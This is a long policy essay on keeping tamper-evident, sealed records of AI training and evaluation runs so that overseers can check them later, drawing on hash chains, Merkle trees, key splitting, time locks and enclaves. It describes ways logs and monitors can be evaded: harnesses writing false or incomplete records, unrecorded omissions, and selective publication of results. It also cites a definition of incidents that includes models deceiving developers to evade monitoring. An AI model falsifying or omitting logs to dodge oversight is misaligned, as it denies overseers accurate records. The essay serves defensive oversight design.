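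- the tools the model could use, and any limits on time or spending;
- the sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the model's answers;
- the number of attempts at each task;
- the version of the scoring program;
- the full transcript of every run;
- every run the developer excluded, with the reason.

The number of attempts is easy to leave out and can change what a result means. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a network on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A report that gives either figure is of little use unless it also gives the number of attempts.

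### How much to store

Transcripts take up little storage. A million test transcripts of one megabyte each would fill one terabyte (TB). Checkpoints are far larger, so the developer has to choose which ones to save.

An illustrative model with one trillion parameters, or weights, takes up about 2 TB at two bytes per weight. To resume training from a checkpoint, the developer also needs the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. In a common set-up, these averages and a more precise copy of the weights add 12 bytes per weight, so a full checkpoint takes up about 14 TB. The table compares four choices for a 90-day training run.

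| What the developer keeps | Storage | What a later checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| A full save every hour | 2,160 × 14 TB, about 30,000 TB (30 petabytes) | Test the model as it stood at any hour, or restart training from there |
| A full save every week | 13 × 14 TB = 182 TB | Restart training from 13 points |
| The weights alone, every day | 90 × 2 TB = 180 TB | Test the model as it stood on any day, but not resume training exactly |
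| Only the hashes of the hourly saves | 2,160 × 32 bytes, about 69 kilobytes | Recognise a save if someone produces it, but not recover a lost one |

Hourly full saves are hard to justify for oversight alone. Combining the other three is a sensible compromise and takes about 362 TB, or 1.2% of the space hourly full saves would need. An overseer who later discovers a dangerous capability could then find the day it appeared. Someone who wanted to check the training itself could restart from the nearest weekly save, if the developer had also kept the data order and random seeds.

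The developer should set the schedule for full saves before training begins, so that it cannot skip days when something embarrassing happens. It should also make an extra full save whenever a monitor raises a serious alarm, and keep every version that it released or gave to evaluators. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the risk of losing records with a sample audit finding in which a company's standard retention rule had purged key incident data before anyone investigated.

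### Chaining records together

Once the developer has made the records, the overseer needs a way to detect later changes. A single file's hash is enough for a single file. For a growing log, the developer can use a hash chain, which Haber and Stornetta (1991) proposed as a way to date digital documents. It works as follows:

1. The developer computes the hash of record 1.
2. It attaches that hash to record 2 and hashes the two together.
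3. It attaches the result to record 3, hashes again, and continues in the same way for every new record.

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record. If someone edits record 3 after the log has reached record 500, all the hashes from position 3 onward change. A chain also fixes the order of the entries, which is why Bayer, Haber and Stornetta recommend it for laboratory notebooks in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992).

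A developer that holds the whole chain can still edit record 3, recompute all the later hashes and present a new chain that is consistent. To make such edits detectable, it must give the latest hash to an outsider as a commitment. An overseer who holds hash 500 can detect a change to any of the first 500 records, but not to record 501. The developer can rewrite whatever it has added since the last commitment, so it should send commitments automatically and often. Each commitment can be as small as 32 bytes, so sending one every hour takes almost no bandwidth or storage.

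A hash can reveal the contents of a very short record. If a file contains only "approved" or "rejected", an outsider can hash both words and see which result matches the file's hash. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and keeping the number with the record.

### Merkle trees and a worked proof

A hash chain can take a lot of work to check when the developer opens only part of its log. To check one early record against a commitment made a million records later, the overseer may have to go through a million steps. Bayer and colleagues reduced this work by arranging the hashes in a tree, a structure the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had earlier used for another purpose.

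To build a Merkle tree, the developer hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. The developer gives only the root to an outsider.

*RFC 9162*, the standard for a public log of website certificates, gives an example with seven records. To check the fourth, an overseer hashes it and combines the result with the hash of the third. This gives the hash of the second pair, which the overseer combines with the hash of the first pair. The overseer then combines that result with the hash that covers records five to seven. If the final hash equals the root, the fourth record was in the tree. The developer needs to supply only three hashes and does not have to reveal the other six records.

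The method becomes much more useful as the log grows. Suppose a developer has lodged the root of a tree of one million transcripts and now discloses transcript number 400,000. The overseer hashes it and combines the result with a neighbouring hash, which gives a hash covering 2 transcripts. Each further step doubles the number covered, up to 524,288 after nineteen steps. In the twentieth step, the overseer adds a hash that covers all the remaining transcripts and compares the result with the root. The developer must supply 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Without the tree, the overseer might need all one million hashes, or 32 megabytes.

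An overseer can therefore verify a single transcript during a restriction, for example after a court orders the developer to release it, while the others remain closed.

The overseer can also check that the developer has only added to the log. Suppose the overseer holds the root from 1 March and receives a new one on 1 June. The developer supplies a short list of hashes from which the overseer can compute both roots. If the results match the roots it holds, the March records are still in the June log, unchanged and in the same order. According to the standard from the RFC Editor, this proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of a million records.

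### Dates and witnesses

Neither a chain nor a tree shows when a record was made. To establish a date, the developer can send the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, names RFC 3161 as the standard for such timestamps. The authority never sees the record, but the overseer has to trust the authority's clock and honesty. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could also issue timestamps with false dates.

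Haber and Stornetta wanted a method that would work even if the timestamping service was dishonest. One way is to publish a document's hash so widely that nobody could replace every copy. Bayer and colleagues suggested combining a day's hashes into one and printing it in a newspaper advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. They also described a way to use the document's hash to select at random the witnesses who must sign, so that the author cannot pick friends.

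A published hash shows that a record existed by a certain date, but the developer could have written the record much earlier. To show that a record is no older than its stated date, the developer can include a value nobody could have predicted, such as the previous day's published root. If a test report contains Monday's root and the developer commits to the report on Tuesday, the developer must have completed it after Monday's root was published and before Tuesday's commitment.

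European rules require developers to keep some records for ten years, and in that time someone may find a weakness in the hash functions or signatures that today's timestamps rely on. Bayer and colleagues showed that the holder can renew a timestamp by stamping the document and its old certificate together under a stronger method, as long as they do so before the old method fails. Renewing the certificate alone, as they had earlier proposed, is not enough if someone can create a second document with the same hash.

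Certificate Transparency, described in RFC 9162, is the most developed system of this kind. Browsers use certificates to tell a bank's real website from a fake one, and the system records those certificates in public logs that can only grow. A log's operator could still show one version to an overseer and another to everyone else. Independent witnesses make this much harder. Each witness keeps the last root it saw and signs a new root only after checking that the new log extends the old one. If an overseer accepts only roots that three of five witnesses have signed, the operator can't maintain two versions unless witnesses collude with it or sign without checking.

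Bayer and colleagues proposed a combination of methods that would suit an AI developer well. The company links its own records in a chain and regularly sends the latest hash to an outside service. The service combines hashes from many companies into a tree, and randomly chosen witnesses certify the root. Outsiders learn almost nothing about the company's work, not even how many tests it ran.

Engineers have begun to apply these tools to AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that signs the complete record of an agent's session, obtains an RFC 3161 timestamp and adds the record to a Merkle log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes one that posts its hashes to a blockchain and encrypts the contents by default, so that the operator can disclose events one at a time. The paper states that this system doesn't try to guarantee completeness. It protects the events it receives but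 cannot detect whether any are missing.

### False records and missing records

A developer can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with aider, a coding harness. A harness is the software that runs an AI agent, passes its requests to tools and usually writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

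Harnesses also lose information without sabotage. SWE-agent, another widely used harness, accepts only one tool request per turn. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model to send only one, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found gaps from these rejections, or from rejections for a similar reason, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The saved records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log.

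Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people which records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but 42% of the originals. By majority vote, groups of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The researchers chose changes that were hard to spot, so readers would probably do better at detecting clumsier ones.

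Missing records are a harder problem, as Zhao shows with a simple proof. Suppose an agent sends three emails, two with permission and one without, and leaves the unpermitted one out of its log. Its log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only the two permitted emails, so nobody can distinguish the two cases using the log alone, no matter how many signatures and timestamps it has.

An overseer can therefore disprove a claim much more easily than confirm it. To disprove the claim that a person approved every email, for example, the overseer needs one reliable record of an email and a complete list of permissions that does not cover that email. To confirm the claim, the overseer needs an independent record that would have captured every violation.

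### Making gaps visible

Serial numbers help an overseer notice some missing records. If the software that assigns jobs to chips gives each job the next number, an overseer who receives jobs 1 to 160 and 162 to 200 knows to ask about job 161. The numbers have to come from a single source that no job can run without. In the invented example of the forty missing runs, the developer had a second cluster. If each cluster had numbered its own jobs, the overseer could have received an unbroken series from one and never learned of the other.

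A run register also records what the developer intends to do. Before each evaluation starts, the developer opens an entry with the model's hash, the test, the planned number of attempts, the scorer version and the rules for excluding runs. It commits to the entry immediately and closes it later with the result or the reason it stopped the run. An entry left open shows that an outcome is missing, and changing the scoring rule after seeing the answers leaves evidence of the change.

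Registers would make it harder to publish only flattering results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one frontier developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. With a register, readers would have seen entries for all 27 versions.

Similarly, an issuer in Certificate Transparency can log a "precertificate" before it issues the real certificate. This signals a "binding intent" to issue the certificate. Anyone who sees the precertificate may presume that the certificate exists, and the issuer is accountable for the certificate even if it never issues one. An overseer could likewise presume that a developer ran any test entered in the register until the developer shows otherwise.

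The comparison also shows why a register can miss worrying tests. The designers of Certificate Transparency expected browsers to reject certificates that are not in a log, which gives issuers a strong reason to log every one. Overseers can similarly refuse to consider any test result that the developer did not register beforehand. This gives the developer a reason to register tests it expects to pass, but it can still run a worrying test in secret. To find such runs, overseers need evidence from outside the register, such as the total computation the chips performed.

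The best protection against both false and missing entries is a second log that the system under examination cannot alter. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at the two points the harness can't bypass, where it calls the model and where it acts on its environment. They then compared the two logs, treating entries found only in the outside log as omissions by the harness and entries found only in the harness's log as false. Under rules fixed before the runs, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Few developers are likely to have such a log already, since none of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

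Zhao recommends naming a second writer, such as a mail gateway, to record each kind of consequential action, and routinely comparing the two records. In Zhao's example, the second writers are other teams in the same firm. That is enough to detect whether an agent concealed an email, because the agent can't reach the gateway's log. But the company controls both logs, so an overseer who suspects the company needs the second writer to be an outsider, such as a cloud provider or an evaluator that runs the test with its own software. Dai and colleagues could check their log against the model provider's stored copies, which matched byte for byte. A frontier developer that tests its own model on its own servers is also the provider, so an overseer would not have that check.

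### Evaluations inside protected hardware

Specialised hardware can provide another account that the developer does not write. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. Through a process called attestation, an outsider can also check which software is running there. Trask and colleagues describe three steps:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, and the processor signs the hashes with a key that only a genuine chip has.
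2. The outsider, or someone it trusts, rebuilds the same software from public source code and computes what the hashes should be.
3. The outsider compares the two sets and checks that the processor's report is fresh by requiring it to include a random number the outsider has just sent. Only then does it send any data.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave to tie a test score to a particular model. The developer loads its encrypted model into the enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, test code and dataset, and publishes the statement in a public log. Users can later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the one the auditor tested, which lets them detect whether the developer swapped models after the evaluation.

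The prototype was slow. The enclave could not use a graphics chip, so the prototype ran a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on an ordinary processor. Producing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without it, and $0.12 on a graphics chip running the uncompressed model. The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one.

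By November 2026, Trask and colleagues had run a similar test on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave that included an Nvidia H100 graphics chip. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, supplied prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. The enclave hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. The researchers put the computing overhead of this kind of enclave at less than 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main source of delay.

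The test still required AVERI to trust Google in several ways. AVERI knowingly accepted a set-up in which it could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, but the group describes these gaps plainly and plans to work on them.

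An attested score can also be wrong. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave releases a single overall result. If the scoring program misses break-ins, as it did in the invented example, the enclave will certify the wrong figure. To catch the mistake, an overseer would need the enclave to release the transcripts as well, at least in encrypted form. A developer that runs the test without an outside auditor could also repeat it in ten enclaves and publish only the best result, unless it had to register each run beforehand.

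The hardware itself may also be insecure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that enclaves on AI chips still need research before regulators can rely on them, and warns that attackers can extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which hardware to trust. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal because a thief needs to break into only one of the machines.

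Size is the more immediate obstacle for frontier models. The H100 in the Gemini test has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the illustrative trillion-parameter model would need 25 of them just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as the next milestone.

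## Sealing records now for access later

An overseer cannot recover a deleted transcript from its hash. To preserve the contents too, the developer can seal the records. It encrypts each record at creation and agrees in advance with the overseer on how the overseer will eventually be able to read it. The records stay secret until then, which addresses most of a developer's reasons for restricting access.

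The two sides have to settle what goes into the sealed archive, who holds the copies, who holds the keys, under what conditions the archive can be opened, and what happens if those conditions are never met. A weak answer to any one of these questions can undermine the rest. For example, a copy in a neutral vault is of little use if the developer has the only key.

### What goes into the archive

Besides the records listed in the previous section, the archive needs whatever an outsider would require to read them, such as scoring code, an index and descriptions of the file formats. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the relevant evidence may be spread across a developer's internal systems, records and teams, so an archive drawn from one system will probably be incomplete. It also says evaluators will probably need the technical staff who did the work. The archive can't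 include everything those staff remember, but the developer can add a short written guide to the records while the people who made them still work there.

If employees choose what to seal, they can leave out the embarrassing runs. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that avoids this problem for training records. It acts as a neutral observer and records the datasets, settings, software environment and resulting model during the run. An evaluation platform could work the same way, encrypting each transcript and sending it to the archive before anyone sees the score.

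Model weights need separate treatment because they are large and could be stolen. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that occasionally save a snapshot of their memory, which contains part of the model. The chip either keeps a short hash of the snapshot or sends the full weights to outside storage. For most purposes, it seems best to store full transcripts and decision records outside the developer, but keep encrypted checkpoints on its premises and send out only their hashes.

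Evaluators should also seal their own test records. OpenAI has offered some outside testers "zero-data retention", under which the company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. This protects the testers' methods but leaves them with the only copy of the records.

### Who holds the copies

| Holder of the copy | Risk of a leak | Risk of destruction | Risk of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
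| Developer | No new risk | High, because its staff control the disks | High |
| Overseer | A new target for thieves; the overseer can also read early if it has the key | Low | Almost none |
| Neutral third party | A new target, but a thief also needs the key | Low, unless the custodian fails or obeys a developer that pays it | Moderate |
| Copies with the developer and a third party, key split among five holders | A thief needs one copy and enough pieces of the key | Someone must destroy both copies, or enough pieces of the key | Several holders must refuse |

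Custody by the overseer seems practical, at least for transcripts, because METR already handles confidential material from competing developers. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, lets only the researchers on an evaluation see the model's outputs, and refers to unreleased models by animal codenames such as "playful-panda". It also keeps a log of slips and near misses. But METR built these controls for evaluations, and an archive that has to last ten years would be a bigger and more tempting target.

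A neutral custodian also has to be financially independent of the developer. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, and the companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. The same rule would suit a custodian, which might otherwise lose a large client if it refused the developer's request to delete a file.

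### Splitting the key

The encrypted archive may be hundreds of terabytes, but its key is a number a few dozen digits long, so control over the key is much easier to divide than control over the archive.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution gives each scientist a single number instead.

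For an archive that any three of five holders can open, it works as follows:

1. The key is a number, say 7. The developer picks a random curve of the form 7 + bx + cx². Suppose it picks b = 2 and c = 1.
2. It calculates the curve's height at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gives 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Each holder receives one of these numbers, called a share.
3. Any three holders can combine their shares, because only one such curve passes through three given points. They work out the curve and find its height at x = 0, which is the key.

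Two holders cannot do this. The curve 9 − x + 2x² also passes through the first two shares, 10 and 15, but would make the key 9, and there is another such curve for every other possible key. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes every possible key equally likely to someone with only two shares, so they learn nothing about the key.

Suppose each holder is available 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of the five are available is:

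- exactly three: 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 7.3%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 32.8%
- all five: 0.9⁵ = 59.0%

The total is 99.1%, compared with 90% for a single keyholder. If the agreement required all five keyholders, they could open the archive only 59% of the time.

To open the archive early, someone must corrupt or rob three of the five holders. If each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupted or robbed, again independently, the chance that this happens to at least three is about 0.12%. The chance of early opening would be 5% with a single keyholder, and about 23% if all five had a full copy of the key, because any one copy would be enough.

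Three holders can also prevent the records from being opened, since the remaining two cannot recover the key. The developer should therefore have at most one share and should not choose the other holders by itself. A reasonable set of holders would be the developer, an evaluator, a regulator, a university and a law firm that does no other work for the developer. The holders' independence matters more than the exact numbers. If three of them store their shares with the same cloud company, a single break-in could expose the key.

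Shamir also shows how to replace all the shares without changing the key. If the holders do this every year and destroy the old shares, a thief who steals two shares in 2027 and one in 2028 cannot combine them. A holder can also receive more than one share, so a court with three, for instance, could open the archive by itself.

The developer should use a separate key for each month and each group of records. Otherwise the holders would have to open two years of records to let an overseer read about one bad week.

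### Locks that open on a date

Time-lock encryption allows sealed records to be opened later without anyone's agreement. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) proposed two methods in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*. One is a puzzle that takes a computer a known amount of time to solve. The solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number. Each squaring requires the previous result, so extra computers hardly help. At an illustrative rate of 10 million squarings a second, a 30-day lock requires about 2.6 × 10¹³ squarings. The person who sets the puzzle knows the large number's two prime factors and can use them to calculate the answer quickly.

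Nobody can time such a puzzle accurately over long periods, because computers get faster. Rivest published one in 1999 that he expected to last 35 years. Two groups solved it in 2019, fifteen years early, according to *tlock* by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler. One group used a single core of an ordinary processor for three and a half years, and the other used specialised hardware for two months. The delay also starts only when someone begins computing, so an overseer who starts a one-year puzzle in June gets the answer the following June, whenever the developer set it. Rivest and colleagues thought their puzzles best suited to periods under a month.

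Their other method relies on agents who publish a new secret at regular intervals. Gailly and colleagues built a practical version on the League of Entropy, a network that, when they wrote, had 23 computers run by different companies, universities and foundations. Every 30 seconds, the members jointly sign the number of the current interval. A developer can encrypt a file to the number of a future interval, and the signature on that number will be the key. To lock a file for a year, it would choose the number 1,051,200 intervals ahead. The members do not need to know that the file exists. Once they publish the signature, the developer can't prevent anyone who has the encrypted file from opening it.

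Anyone can open a time-locked file after its release date, which is too much access for AI records. The developer can prevent this by encrypting the file to the overseer's public key before time-locking it, so that opening it also requires the overseer's private key. The overseer should also have its own copy of the encrypted file, because a time lock does not stop the developer from deleting the only copy. The remaining risk is that enough network members could collude to produce future signatures early, or that so many could leave that nobody can open the file. Gailly and colleagues reported that the network had run for over two years without interruption, which is encouraging but much shorter than the ten years that European rules require some records to be kept.

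Time locks suit fixed dates because the network signs every interval regardless of what happens in the world. It does not produce a signature only when a particular event occurs, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The essay *Time-lock encryption* uses the example of an assassination, noting that it is hard to see how abstract mathematics could be used to detect one and decrypt a file in response. *Blockchain-based Decentralized Time Lock Machines* (2024) presents a prototype that splits a secret among participants and rewards them automatically through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain. Even with such a system, someone would have to report that an incident had occurred, and the other participants would have to decide whether to believe the report.

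A time lock also cannot be extended. A transcript that describes a working attack on software will open on the chosen day even if nobody has repaired the software by then. Minutes of a release decision are safer to lock this way because they usually become less sensitive with age.

### What opens the archive

| Trigger | Who decides that it has happened | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Anyone with a calendar | May come too late to affect a decision |
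| An incident | The developer, unless the agreement names someone else | Outsiders may not know about it |
| A court order | A judge | Slow |
| A regulator's finding | The regulator | The regulator may need the records to reach the finding |
| A model's release | Anyone | Never happens for models used only internally |

An agreement that opens sealed records after an incident needs to define "incident." The Frontier Act, a federal bill, offers a usable definition in its July text (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Its "critical safety incidents" include theft of or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. Proof of this deception might exist only in the sealed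 transcripts, so a credible written report from a victim, an employee or the developer should be enough to open the relevant records. The agreement should name a neutral person to judge whether a report is credible.

A regulator faces the same problem if the records are unsealed only after a final finding of wrongdoing, because it may need the records to make that finding. It would be better to unseal them when the regulator opens a formal investigation, which it can do on partial evidence. Courts can also order access before ruling on wrongdoing, but not quickly. In the ChatGPT case, about eight months passed between the order to preserve logs and the ruling that upheld the order to hand over a sample.

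A model's release is a useful trigger for sealing records because it is easy to observe and outsiders then begin to bear the risk. But it would not have covered the pre-release model in the July attack on Hugging Face, which was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, according to OpenAI (2026). A model's first use by agents inside the company should therefore also trigger sealing.

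No single trigger is good enough, so an agreement should list several and let any of them open the archive. Only the named overseer should get access, and only to records for the model and period in question.

### What happens if nothing opens it

The default at expiry matters more than any of the triggers because it determines who gains from delay. Suppose an archive expires after 24 months and an arbitrator takes six months to settle a disputed request. If the overseer asks for access in month 20 and the developer objects, the arbitrator will rule in month 26. If the agreement provides for deletion at expiry, the records will be gone two months before the ruling, and the developer will have prevented access simply by objecting. If the archive opens at expiry instead, the objection will delay access by four months.

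A third default keeps the archive sealed until both sides agree to open it. This saves the records but gives the developer no reason ever to agree. A default of deletion can also become a threat. In 2021 Iran said it would erase its sealed camera recordings if sanctions were not lifted within three months.

The safest rule is to open the archive to the overseer when the seal expires, unless the developer persuades a neutral decision-maker that opening particular records would cause a specific harm. Even then, the developer should get a fixed-length extension for those records, not permission to delete them. Nobody should delete anything while a request is pending.

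The two sides can also make this default binding by locking a second copy of the key so that it becomes available on the expiry date. Three of the five holders could still open the archive earlier, but even all five together could not keep it closed after that date. This rules out extensions, so it suits only records that will be safe for the overseer to read by then.

Developers may object, with some justification, that an overseer guaranteed access to the records later has less reason to compromise now. But waiting also hurts the overseer, because two-year-old transcripts often describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

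### Checking that sealed records still exist

An overseer who waits two years for an archive needs to know in the meantime that it still exists, because whoever stores it may have reasons to let it decay. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues point out in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that a storage company might discard files its clients rarely open and resell the space, or hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation.

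The overseer can check without downloading the archive or reading any of it:

1. At sealing, the developer divides the encrypted data into numbered blocks, builds a Merkle tree over them and gives the overseer the root.
2. On a day of its choosing, the overseer picks block numbers at random and sends them to the custodian.
3. The custodian returns those blocks within a fixed time, with the hashes that connect each one to the root.
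4. The overseer checks the hashes. It sees only encrypted data, so it learns nothing about the contents.

Suppose the custodian has lost a fraction *f* of the blocks. A randomly chosen block is intact with probability 1 − *f*. If the overseer makes *n* independent choices, all of them land on intact blocks with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding the loss is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

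If 1% of the blocks are lost, 459 checks will find the loss with 99% probability, because the chance that every check misses it is 0.99^459, or just under 0.01. Ateniese and colleagues give almost the same number, 460 checks for a file of 10,000 blocks.

The formula does not include the size of the archive. The 362-terabyte archive from the previous section would have 362 million one-megabyte blocks, but the overseer would still need only 459 of them, or 459 megabytes. The overseer can also spread the checks over several months. With 100 new random checks a month, it has a 63% chance of finding a 1% loss in the first month and a 99.3% chance within five months.

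Ateniese and colleagues reduce the traffic further. Before storage, the data's owner gives each block a short tag that only someone with a secret key can make. To answer a challenge, the custodian combines the chosen blocks and their tags into one short proof and sends that instead of the blocks. The challenge and the proof are each slightly more than a thousand bits. In an AI archive, the overseer would have to make the tags, because a developer with the secret key could forge proofs for blocks it had deleted.

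Random checks are good at finding neglect but are likely to miss a targeted deletion. If the developer destroys a single incriminating block out of a million, 459 checks have less than a 0.05% chance of finding it. To reach 99%, the overseer would have to check 990,000 different blocks. Ateniese and colleagues propose adding an error-correcting code, which stores redundant data so that anyone can rebuild a file after a small loss. The developer must then damage many blocks to destroy a transcript for good, and random checks will probably find that damage. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that, with reasonable settings, this cuts the chance of a successful attack from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

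An archive can pass all these checks and still contain junk. Rivest and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own scheme, an observer cannot tell what an encrypted message contains, if anything, until it is opened. The overseer should therefore ask for a trial opening soon after sealing. If a tenth of the files are junk, opening 20 at random has an 88% chance of revealing at least one, by the same formula. The trial could take place on a neutral computer cluster that both sides trust, as in a proposal described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The cluster would report only whether each file was a readable transcript from the right model.

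### Precedents in software and finance

Companies that depend on a supplier's software often ask for source-code escrow. The supplier deposits its source code with an agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product.

The records of American broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, offer a closer parallel because a regulator is involved. FINRA, the body that examines most of these firms, compares the old and new versions of the federal rule on electronic records in *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022). Under the old version, firms had to keep records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase and store a duplicate separately. They also had to find an independent third party that would promise to give regulators access if the firm didn't. Finally, they had to either keep available the information needed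 to find and read the records or place the file formats and source code in escrow.

The Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed the rule in 2022. A firm may now use ordinary storage if it keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. A senior executive can make the promise of access in place of the third party, and the escrow option is gone. The law firm Davis Polk reports that many broker-dealers had worried about the data and cybersecurity risks of giving a third party access, which AI developers also fear.

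AI overseers should copy the older version. An executive's promise works reasonably well in finance because the Commission has the legal power to examine a broker's records and punish a firm that hides them. METR has no such power, and an executive who promised it access would still take orders from the company that wanted to withhold the records.

According to FINRA, under the current rule a cloud company that stores a broker's records can promise the Commission in writing that it will not impede an examination or obstruct a trustee who is liquidating the brokerage. A similar promise from an AI developer's cloud provider would protect the archive if the developer went bankrupt. However, the rule offers no model for deciding when a sealed archive should open, because regulators can already demand a broker's records at any time.

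No frontier developer is publicly known to have placed its training or evaluation records in an escrow of this kind, although one might exist under a confidential contract. ITPro's account of OpenAI's November agreements mentions no copy of the records outside the company. OpenAI encrypted the model involved in the Hugging Face attack, but as a security measure under its own control. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* lists no duty to deposit records with anyone.

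### Leaks, personal data and cost

Developers' strongest objection is that every additional copy is another thing to steal. Hurel and colleagues identify accidental exposure and "access persistence" as security risks, and both could affect a long-lived archive. Encryption removes much of the danger because a thief would also need three shares of the key, but a thief could keep the encrypted files for years and wait for the shares to leak or for someone to break the cipher. This is a good reason to exclude weights and details about pathogens from any outside copy, but not to exclude transcripts of routine tests. When the archive opens, the overseer can also read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises instead of taking them away.

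Even an archive of the developer's own tests and its internal agents' runs may contain customer data, for example when an agent reads a support ticket. Encrypting that data does not end the developer's legal duties to the customer. If the developer gives each of these records its own key, it can meet a demand for erasure by destroying every copy of the key it kept. At least three of the five holders must also destroy their shares, since two shares reveal nothing about the key. The hash and the stated reason for the erasure stay in the log.

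Storage is cheap by the standards of frontier AI. At an illustrative price of $20 per terabyte per month, a terabyte of transcripts costs $240 a year and the full 362 terabytes about $87,000. Lawyers, security reviews and the engineers who connect the archive to the developer's systems will probably cost far more. The developer will usually have to pay, and it should pay the custodian for the whole period in advance. Otherwise it could end the arrangement, and perhaps the archive, by not paying an invoice.

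## Iran's sealed camera recordings as a test of delayed access

The IAEA tried delayed access in Iran from February 2021 to June 2022. Its cameras kept recording in Iranian workshops, while the recordings stayed in the country under seal for inspectors to view later. By May 2025 the agency had concluded that it had permanently lost the knowledge it had hoped to preserve.

### What the cameras were for

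Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work and much closer monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later.

Ordinary inspections track nuclear material. The extra monitoring also covered the equipment for processing it, especially centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Inspectors who know how many centrifuges Iran has made, and where each one is, can tell whether enough are missing to equip a secret plant. The agency therefore had cameras in the workshops that made rotor tubes and bellows, the main spinning parts. It also had one instrument measuring enrichment at Natanz and another measuring production at Khondab of heavy water, which some reactors need.

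### The agreement and its lapse

In early 2021 Iran announced that a new law required it to stop the extra monitoring. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned that the agency might never recover the knowledge it needed to resume its work. On 21 February he and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation agreed on an arrangement for up to three months. Iran announced that it would hand over the recordings only if the United States lifted its sanctions within three months, and would otherwise erase them. The joint statement, which the agency printed in a 2021 report titled *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, contains nothing about sanctions or deletion.

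On 24 May the two sides extended the arrangement by a month, according to the IAEA. Four days later Iran denied extending it and wrote that it had "decided not to erase the recorded data" for up to a month. The recordings were safe until 24 June on either account, but on Iran's the agency had no agreement to rely on. The IAEA reported that when that date passed, Iran had not answered Grossi's letter asking what would happen next. The agency heard only informally that its cameras were still running.

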